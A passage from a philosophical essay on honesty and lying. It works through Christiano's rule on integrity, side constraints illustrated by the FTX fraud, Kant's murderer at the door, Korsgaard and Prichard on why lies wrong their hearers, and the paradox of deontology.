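A further argument concerns acts that others will probably not detect. Suppose Bob can gain 10 by treating Alice badly. If she has a 50 percent chance of noticing, and would then withdraw trust worth 40 to him, he expects to lose 20. If she has only a 5 percent chance and reacts in the same way, he expects to lose just 2. But Christiano thinks she will react about ten times as strongly:

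| | 50% detection | 5% detection, same reaction | 5% detection, reaction ten times as strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from cheating | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Loss if Alice notices | 40 | 40 | 400 |
| Expected loss | 20 | 2 | 20 |
| Overall result | −10 | +8 | −10 |

He gives several reasons. To discourage cheating she rarely notices, Alice has to punish it more when she does notice it. She also has only a tenth as many observations of how people behave when they are unlikely to be caught, so she learns much more from each one. And most people think cheating in such circumstances is better evidence of someone's real character.

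This is plausible for a husband who reads his wife's diary or an accountant who steals from a client with dementia. But the reaction can't keep growing as detection becomes less likely, because Alice can only stop trusting Bob once. If all her trust is worth 400 to him and the chance of detection is one in a thousand, he expects to lose 0.4 and gain 10. Christiano accepts that the argument fails in extreme cases where nobody could learn or infer anything about the act, but he replies that these are very rare, since every possible source of information has to fail together. He also thinks a simple policy is easier to follow than a calculation about when to be slightly dishonest. If perfect integrity is best for everyone and nearly best for him, he is happy to give up the small difference.

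The rule doesn't prohibit all lies. Christiano says he would probably lie if someone asked him a question he didn't want to answer and refusing would reveal the secret. For example, a manager might deny that her company is up for sale because employees would infer from "I can't comment" that it is. If everyone knew she would always deny it, they would learn nothing from her denial, but the secret would be safe. Promises aren't absolute under the rule either. If breaking the promise to his friend would gain 60 instead of 10, the net gain would be 60 − 50 = 10, and he would break it.

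One commenter objected that Christiano had not shown his rule to be better than ordinary standards of trustworthiness. The commenter pointed out that people tell their families "I'll be there for you whatever happens", and that anyone who added a list of exceptions would seem cold and lose their family's trust. Christiano answered that the sentence is straightforward if the speaker means what the listener will understand by it. The commenter also said that an ideal utilitarian would do whatever was best, counting the effects on trust, and would need no such rule. Christiano replied that such a utilitarian should try to become a different kind of person as soon as possible, for the reason the hitchhiker's case shows.

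About six years later, Christiano still broadly endorsed the rule but was less sure about everything connected with it. He had become more reluctant to retaliate against people who wrong him. He also thought his earlier attempts to justify every moral norm on consequentialist grounds had involved some motivated reasoning and philosophical error. He still tried to act with integrity, and now regarded this commitment as more secure than any single argument for it.

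### Adopting side constraints

A *side constraint* is a limit on what an agent may do in pursuit of any goal, including the goal of having the limit respected more often. The term comes from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Suppose the head of an exchange could stop two rivals from deceiving their customers by deceiving her own. She should do it if her goal is to have as few deceptions as possible, but not if she has a side constraint against deception.

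Some consequentialists have proposed that consequentialists should acquire such constraints. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum in August 2022, three months before FTX collapsed, recommended this in its title. A constraint is quicker to apply than Christiano's rule and leaves less room for error, because a founder doesn't have to estimate what her customers' trust is worth. If she estimates it at 5 when it is worth 50, she will break a promise for a gain of 10 and think that she has passed Christiano's test.

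Christiano considered constraints of this kind and found them both too demanding and too weak. The people he knew who took promises most seriously hardly ever made any. And someone who keeps only her literal promises can still mislead, abandon or exploit an ally in ways she never promised to avoid. A constraint against deception would cover more than one against breaking promises, but it would be harder to tell exactly what it forbids. Bankman-Fried's customers needed protection from false statements, from silence about Alameda and from the use of their money.

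A consequentialist who adopts a constraint because it is useful also faces MacIntosh's reversion problem, since she still has a reason to drop it whenever that would do more good. She could make the constraint so strong a habit that she no longer considers dropping it. She could also come to believe that deception wrongs people whatever its results, though she would then no longer be a pure consequentialist. A consequentialist adviser might still approve, because the belief would help her keep a useful constraint.

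Many people want to allow for emergencies, so they accept a constraint that can be broken when enough is at stake. This can leave the decision to the agent's own utility calculation again. Suppose the rule against fraud can be broken to save 1,000 lives. If a charity can save a life for about $5,000, a founder who expects to donate $1 billion of stolen money expects to save 200,000 lives, so the rule would permit the kind of fraud it was meant to forbid. An exception limited to immediate and visible dangers would be safer, since a founder's hopes for next year's donations would not count. The rule would still sometimes forbid an act that would have saved thousands of lives, and anyone who adopts a side constraint has to accept that.

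### People who lie too little

Advice to be more honest helps people who lie too much, but some people may lie too little. They hurt a dying relative with an unnecessary truth, give away a friend's secret because they can't bear to deny it, or never promise anything in case they fail. People who read essays about integrity are probably more scrupulous than average, so the advice may mostly reach those who need it least. Christiano says he often finds it hard to be unpleasant even when he should be, and that he wanted a precise definition of integrity partly so he could relax where it didn't apply.

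Tomasik accepts lies such as telling a friend that a dress suits her, hiding something learned in confidence, or refusing to betray friends who have broken an oppressive law. He thinks someone who insists on honesty while informing on friends for smoking marijuana is just being a jerk.

Some evidence suggests that kind lies don't destroy trust. In *Prosocial Lies* (2015), Emma Levine and Maurice Schweitzer let participants see whether another person had told a lie that benefited someone else or a truth that did not. Participants then entrusted more money to the kind liars. They trusted the liars' goodwill, but the lies made them doubt the liars' integrity. A patient may value goodwill in a friend and still prefer a doctor who never tells comforting lies.

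Christiano's rule helps separate these lies from those at FTX. If everyone knew that a host praises every dish his guests bring, his praise would be less informative, but the guests would still enjoy the evening and might still like to hear it. If everyone had known that Bankman-Fried would call FTX "fine" whether or not it could repay its customers, they would have kept trying to withdraw their money, and he would have had no reason to say it.

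## Kant's murderer at the door: honesty that does not rest on consequences

Christiano's rule probably permits a lie that saves a friend's life, since people would trust him more if they knew he would lie in that case. Immanuel Kant held that nobody has a right to lie even then. His reasons don't depend on what the lie would achieve or on what the liar wants.

The French politician Benjamin Constant provoked Kant's essay on the subject. In a 1796 pamphlet, he attacked a "German philosopher" for claiming that it would be a crime to lie to a murderer who asks whether the friend he is chasing is hiding in our house. Allen Wood's introduction to Kant's essay recounts that a German translation appeared the next year, and that its editor, Karl Friedrich Cramer, added that Constant meant Kant. According to *Bidding farewell to Kant's 'murderer at the door'* (Timmermann, 2025), Kant had never defended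 such an absolute duty in print until *On a Supposed Right to Tell Lies from Benevolent Motives* (1797).

Augustine had discussed the example long before Kant, and eighteenth-century academics used it much as philosophers now use the trolley problem. Neither Constant nor Kant mentions a door, and in some versions the pursuer bursts into the room with his sword drawn. Timmermann thinks Kant ignores the option of staying silent because the murderer is threatening to kill the householder too unless he answers yes or no.

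Constant argued that duties correspond to rights, so we owe the truth only to someone who has a right to it, and that nobody has a right to a truth that injures others. Most people would probably say something similar.

### Kant's reply to Constant

Kant answers that we owe truthfulness, which means saying what we believe, to everyone whenever we cannot avoid answering. In his view, we control whether we are truthful, but truth itself isn't a possession that we can owe to one person and withhold from another. He agrees that the householder's lie does the murderer no wrong, since the murderer has no business forcing him to speak, but he thinks it wrongs humanity in general. By lying, the householder does what he can to make people's statements unbelievable, and all rights that rest on contracts depend on people believing each other. A lie therefore "vitiates the source of justice" even if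 it hurts nobody in particular.

Kant's claim is about the principle. As a prediction it would be absurd, because one lie to a murderer won't make anyone doubt a bicycle seller's promise. He says that a man who is asked to be truthful and first wants to consider possible exceptions is already a potential liar. But the principle "be truthful, except to someone who will use the truth to commit murder" could also apply to everyone, and contracts would survive it. Kant insists that exceptions destroy a principle's universality, but doesn't explain why a principle with a built-in exception can't be universal. Timmermann calls the argument from contracts "woefully inadequate" and points out that the Göttingen scholar Johann David Michaelis had already published it in 1750.

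Kant's other argument is about who is responsible for the results. Suppose the householder honestly says that his friend is inside, but the friend has slipped out unnoticed. The murderer searches the house, and neighbours may arrive in time to catch him. If the householder had lied, the murderer might have left, met the friend in the street and killed him. Kant says the householder would then be responsible for the death, even in court, however unforeseeable it was. He holds that someone who tells the truth is not responsible for what the murderer does with it.

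Kant's argument is about who is responsible for a death, not about whether lying is too risky. Suppose the householder is 95 percent sure that his friend is still upstairs, and the murderer will kill the friend if he finds him. The friend then has a 95 percent chance of dying if the householder tells the truth and a 5 percent chance if he lies. Kant doesn't need to dispute these numbers, because he holds the liar partly responsible for a death that follows a lie, but only the murderer responsible for one that follows a truthful answer. He even describes the harm done by the truth as an accident. It is hard to see why lying should make the householder answerable for a death he could not have foreseen, when telling the truth excuses him from one he fully expects.

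Kant's reasons for condemning lying changed over the years, so rejecting both arguments doesn't refute all of them. Timmermann explains that in the 1770s Kant based truthfulness on a tacit social contract, which allowed some untruths in extreme cases. By the 1790s he regarded truthfulness as an absolute duty that speakers owe to themselves, because lying corrupts the liar. The 1797 essay belongs to his philosophy of law and leaves this duty aside.

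### Korsgaard on what a lie does to the person who hears it

Korsgaard (1986), in *The Right to Lie*, looks for a better argument in Kant's general theory. Its central principle, the categorical imperative, comes in several versions, and she thinks they lead to different conclusions about lying to the murderer.

Under the Formula of Universal Law, people should act only on principles they could also want everyone to act on. On Korsgaard's interpretation, an act fails this test if it would no longer achieve its purpose once everyone did it. Borrowing money with a false promise to repay fails, because if everyone in need of cash did this, no lender would believe them. But lying to the murderer at the door passes, because the lie would still work if everyone lied to murderers. Korsgaard assumes that the murderer hides his intentions and thinks the householder doesn't know he is a murderer, so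 he would still believe the answer.

Timmermann finds this questionable, since the murderer in the traditional story openly waves a weapon. Why should it be permissible to lie to a devious murderer but not to an honest one? Korsgaard accepts that her argument doesn't cover a murderer who announces his plans. Her test also seems too permissive in another case she imagines, in which a philanthropist pretends to conduct a survey to find suitable people to give money to. A man who sees through this could lie to qualify, and his lie would pass the test for the same reason. Korsgaard concedes that she can't show this lie to be impermissible, but she thinks the man has no moral reason to tell it and should just say that he knows what is going on. Alexander Pruss, in *Kantian Maxims and Lying*, argues that the Formula of Universal Law forbids lying to the murderer after all.

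The Formula of Humanity tells people to treat others always as ends and never merely as means. Korsgaard takes this to rule out any way of acting that the other person *cannot* agree to, whether or not he would mind it. Suppose a man borrows €100 and promises to repay it, with no intention of doing so. If the lender doesn't know this, she can't agree to it. If she does know and hands over the money anyway, she is giving him a present or pretending to believe him. She still hasn't accepted a false promise, because that works only on someone who doesn't know it is false. Korsgaard says that a lie treats a person's reason as a tool, just as force treats her body as one. The liar works out which statement will produce the decision he wants.

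This gives the bicycle buyer a complaint that doesn't depend on whether anyone finds out. If the seller never meant to deliver, the buyer thought he was choosing to buy a bicycle when he was handing over €200 for nothing. Her secrecy doesn't weaken his complaint, because it made his agreement impossible. The argument also applies when the liar means well, or when the victim would have been happy with the result. It fits a seller who lied from the start better than one who made a sincere promise and changed her mind on Thursday, although the second seller also uses the buyer's money for a purpose he had no chance to accept.

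### An exception for dealing with evil

If every lie is wrong for this reason, the lie to the murderer is wrong too. Korsgaard thinks this is correct as an ideal, but that people shouldn't always live up to it. She borrows a structure from John Rawls, who worked out what a just society would be like if everyone complied with its principles, and then asked separately what to do when they don't. In her version, the Formula of Humanity governs ordinary life. When someone is dealing with evil, it becomes a goal to work towards, and the less strict Formula of Universal Law sets the limit that nobody may cross. Kant treated war this way. He didn't think a nation's duty to seek peace obliged it to be an easy victim, and he proposed rules for fighting that kept a later peace possible.

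The householder then has two reasons to lie. He has a duty to help his friend, and he owes it to himself not to let a murderer use his honesty as a resource. In his lectures, Kant called a lie in such circumstances a "weapon of defense". This also answers Timmermann's question about the honest murderer, because a person may lie to resist force as well as to resist another lie. Korsgaard adds in a note that Kant thought lying worse than coercion, so overpowering the murderer would be better still. Cardinal Newman likewise recommended knocking the man down and calling the police.

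Korsgaard objects to the common view that it is all right to lie when the truth would have terrible consequences. She says it leaves everyone to decide how terrible the consequences must be, and invites the question of why slightly bad ones don't justify a small lie. Her own exception depends on what the other person is doing. It covers the murderer because he is trying to make the householder his accomplice. It wouldn't have let Bankman-Fried deceive FTX's customers, however many lives his donations might have saved, because they were not trying to use him for anything evil. Someone who is quick to see evil in his opponents could still abuse the exception. Korsgaard says that her argument about deceivers doesn't allow lying to people merely because their purposes seem bad, but she is less exact about which circumstances count as evil.

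### Whether duty needs a further reason

Korsgaard explains why a lie is wrong in terms of the person who hears it, without mentioning what the liar gains. H. A. Prichard, an English philosopher whom Hurka considers central to the history of ethics (*Underivative Duty*, 2014), thought it was a basic error to look for a gain. His *Does Moral Philosophy Rest on a Mistake?* (1912) begins with somebody who notices how much she gives up to meet her obligations and asks why she should meet them. Philosophers have usually answered that doing so will make her happier or produce something good. Prichard thinks neither answer can succeed.

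Suppose someone convinces the bicycle seller that delivering will benefit her, perhaps by telling her that the buyer has influential friends. Prichard says that such an answer, even if correct, "only makes us want to keep" our engagements. It doesn't show that we ought to. If she then learns that the buyer has no such friends, she loses her reason for wanting to deliver, but she doesn't seem to lose the obligation.

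The appeal to good results avoids this difficulty, but Prichard thinks it misdescribes what people believe. When we recognise that we ought to pay a debt, we aren't thinking of the comfort the money will bring the creditor, and we think we should pay even if the money would do slightly more good elsewhere. Saying that paying is good in itself doesn't help either. An act is good in this sense because of its motive, and if the motive is a sense of duty, the person must already have recognised the duty.

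Prichard concludes that we grasp obligations directly, as we grasp that a three-sided figure must have three angles. Asking for a reason makes sense only while the description of the act is incomplete. A man told to give his neighbour a present may ask why, but once he remembers that the neighbour has done him a kindness, there is nothing further to prove. For truthfulness, the missing fact is that others are trusting us to speak the truth. Just as someone who begins to doubt that 7 × 4 is 28 should do the sum again, Prichard advises someone who begins to doubt that he should pay his debts to put himself in the debtor's situation, or imagine it vividly, and see what he thinks.

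An obvious objection is that people disagree about their duties, as they rarely do about triangles. Prichard replies that some people are less morally developed or haven't thought carefully about the facts. But Kant and Constant could each have said this of the other, and Prichard gives them no independent way to settle who is right. When duties conflict, he asks which obligation is greater instead of which act would do more good. On this view, the duty to be truthful doesn't depend on consequences, but the householder could still decide that his duty to protect his friend is greater.

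### The wrong kind of reason

Prichard's argument also supports an objection to Hobbes and Gauthier that would hold even if all their calculations were right. They try to show that cheating a buyer is bad for the seller. In their account, the buyer matters only because his trust, and other people's, is useful to her. But most people think cheating him is wrong because of what it does to *him*. He paid and relied on her word, and now he has no bicycle.

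People react differently to imprudence and dishonesty. If the seller forgets to insure her shop and it burns down, she may feel foolish, and her friends will be sorry for her. If she cheats a buyer, they will blame her, and she ought to feel guilty towards the buyer. It would be odd for her to apologise to him for failing to protect her own long-term interests. Someone who is honest out of self-interest also treats every duty as a burden, so she will look for ways to lighten it.

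Gauthier left room for sympathy, but he wanted an argument for people who feel none, and the buyer's disappointment alone gives them no reason to act. Hume's sensible knave could read Kant, Korsgaard and Prichard and still keep the money, and a reason that can't motivate him is no answer to him.

Prichard does think that a sense of obligation can move people, separately from any desire. He says that a person acting on it has no purpose, in the sense of an outcome she wants and is trying to bring about. But the knave may lack this motive, or have too little of it. Prichard could then say only that the knave fails to see something true. That failure doesn't refute it, just as a person who can't follow a proof doesn't refute the proof. This is a reasonable defence of the claim that the knave ought to be honest, but it doesn't show that he is irrational, as Hobbes and Gauthier hoped to do.

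Korsgaard tries to close this gap. She argues that a cheat treats his reason for acting as stronger than the same reason in anyone else, merely because it is his. If his wish for an extra €150 justifies cheating the buyer, then the buyer's equal wish would justify cheating him. This argument works against a knave who claims to be justified in a sense that others should accept. But a knave may claim only that cheating serves his goals, and admit that cheating him would serve the buyer's. He would need a further reason to care about justifying himself to others, and perhaps no such reason can be given to someone who doesn't already care.

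### Lying once to prevent more lies

Counting a lie as a bad outcome in an agent's utility function doesn't seem to capture the views of Kant and Prichard. By that count, the exchange head should deceive if it would prevent two rivals' deceptions, but most people think she shouldn't. *Paradox of Deontology* (Hurley, 2013) describes the same puzzle for lying, injuring and killing. (Deontological theories hold that some acts are wrong even when they would have the best results.)

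Five of Nina's colleagues at a bicycle shop are each about to tell a customer that a cracked frame is sound. She can stop them only by telling one customer a lie that will empty the shop. If her utility function scores every lie by anyone as −1, lying gives −1 and refusing gives −5, so she should lie. Robert Nozick called the corresponding view about rights a "utilitarianism of rights". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* points out that it is still a form of consequentialism, because it tells people to maximize something good.

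If Nina counted only her own lies, she would refuse to lie to the customer, since refusing scores 0 and lying scores −1. But suppose her manager asks on Monday whether she can work the next day. She knows that if she does, he will pressure her into lying to two customers, and that she can avoid this only by inventing a dentist's appointment. One lie now would prevent two of her own later, so under this ranking she should lie to the manager.

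*The Intrapersonal Paradox of Deontology* (2019) discusses the same problem with killing. Philosophers often explain constraints by saying that they give each agent a reason not to kill, and no reason to minimise killing in general. But this doesn't settle whether an agent may kill one person to prevent herself from killing five. The article rejects the view that she may, and argues that constraints must be relative to the time of the act as well as to the agent. For Nina, the three rankings give these scores:

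| What scores −1 | To prevent five lies by others | To prevent two later lies of her own |
|---|---|---|
| Any lie by anyone | Lie: −1, refuse: −5 | Lie: −1, refuse: −2 |
| Any lie by Nina | Lie: −1, refuse: 0 | Lie: −1, refuse: −2 |
| A lie by Nina now | Lie: −1, refuse: 0 | Lie: −1, refuse: 0 |

A consequentialised rule against lying therefore has to rank *her* lying *now* last, because only the third ranking requires Nina to refuse in both cases. Oddly, that ranking gives her no reason on Monday to avoid Tuesday's lies, even by honest means such as asking a friend to swap shifts. She could give later lies a small weight, such as −0.01 each, but then 101 later lies would outweigh one now. To match an absolute rule, she must rank lying now as worse than any number of later lies, and count later lies only when choosing between honest options.

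If the ranking is tied to the agent, honest people also no longer share a goal. Suppose Nina and her colleague Omar will each tell two lies tomorrow unless the other tells one today. If each wants only to minimise their own lies, they face the prisoner's dilemma again. Each does better by refusing to lie today, whatever the other does, so they tell two lies each when they could have told one each.

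Pettit (2024) says in *Direct Consequentialism, Unlimited* that someone who honours a value such as respect without promoting it overall is in effect promoting her own delivery of it. Nina's dentist appointment shows that this description needs a limit in time, because if she were promoting her own honesty over the whole week, she would lie to her manager.

### Whether such a rule is irrational

If lies are so bad, why refuse to tell one lie to prevent five? The philosopher Samuel Scheffler raised this objection to rules that forbid an act even when it would prevent more acts of the same kind, and it is the main reason for thinking such rules irrational.

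Kant's essay suggests the reply that the five colleagues are responsible for their own lies. Korsgaard similarly says that on Kant's view people aren't supposed to manage each other's conduct. But this reply can't explain why Nina should refuse to lie to her manager, because the two lies she would prevent by lying are also hers. In *Deontology, Rationality, And Agent-centered Restrictions*, Brandon Hogan considers a reply inspired by Kant's essay, along with appeals to personal integrity and moral worth, and concludes that they don't refute the charge of inconsistency.

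Nozick's defence starts from the people an agent would use. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2022) explains that a hammer exists for others to use, but a person has a life of his own. Using him for someone else's benefit fails to respect that "his is the only life he has". The customer Nina deceives gets nothing in return when five strangers hear the truth, and there is no larger being who bears the one loss and receives the five gains. The same reasoning applies to her manager, who gains nothing from her honesty towards Tuesday's customers.

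But the five customers have separate lives too, and each of them is about to be deceived. That separateness explains why a benefit to one person doesn't compensate another, but it doesn't yet explain why Nina should protect the one instead of the five. In *Prerogatives, Restrictions, and Rights* (2005), Eric Mack says that Nozick never gave side constraints a sustained justification, and tries to supply one. He argues that each person may decline to sacrifice herself for the best overall outcome, and that this freedom would be worth little if others could override it whenever that served the overall good. His argument works best against force, so a defender would have to add that deceiving someone into serving a cause also overrides his freedom to refuse.

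Frances Kamm, Thomas Nagel and Warren Quinn defend constraints by appealing to a value, roughly that of being someone whom others may not use in the ways the constraints forbid. McNaughton and Rawling challenge this approach in *On Defending Deontology*. They prefer an older view, associated with W. D. Ross, that what is right does not depend on what is good. Their position fits Prichard's warning against basing duties on good results. If the rule against lying does not depend on the good it does, it is no objection to the rule that a lie would do more good.

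A defender can also reject the question's assumption that Nina must be trying to reduce the number of lies. Pomona College's course notes on Nozick observe that refusing to minimise violations would be irrational if respecting rights were a goal, but Nozick denies that it is one. Neumann (2020), in *Side Constraint Morality*, notes that the Ten Commandments tell people what to do and what not to do, without telling them to maximise or minimise anything. Someone who follows such a commandment consistently isn't pursuing a goal badly. The charge of irrationality succeeds only if all rational action aims at an outcome, as a straightforward maximiser will think. Kant and Prichard would say that he has assumed what they deny, but most people who accept constraints also feel that the numbers matter. They would refuse to lie to one customer to prevent five ordinary lies, but would find it much harder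 to refuse if the one lie prevented five murders.
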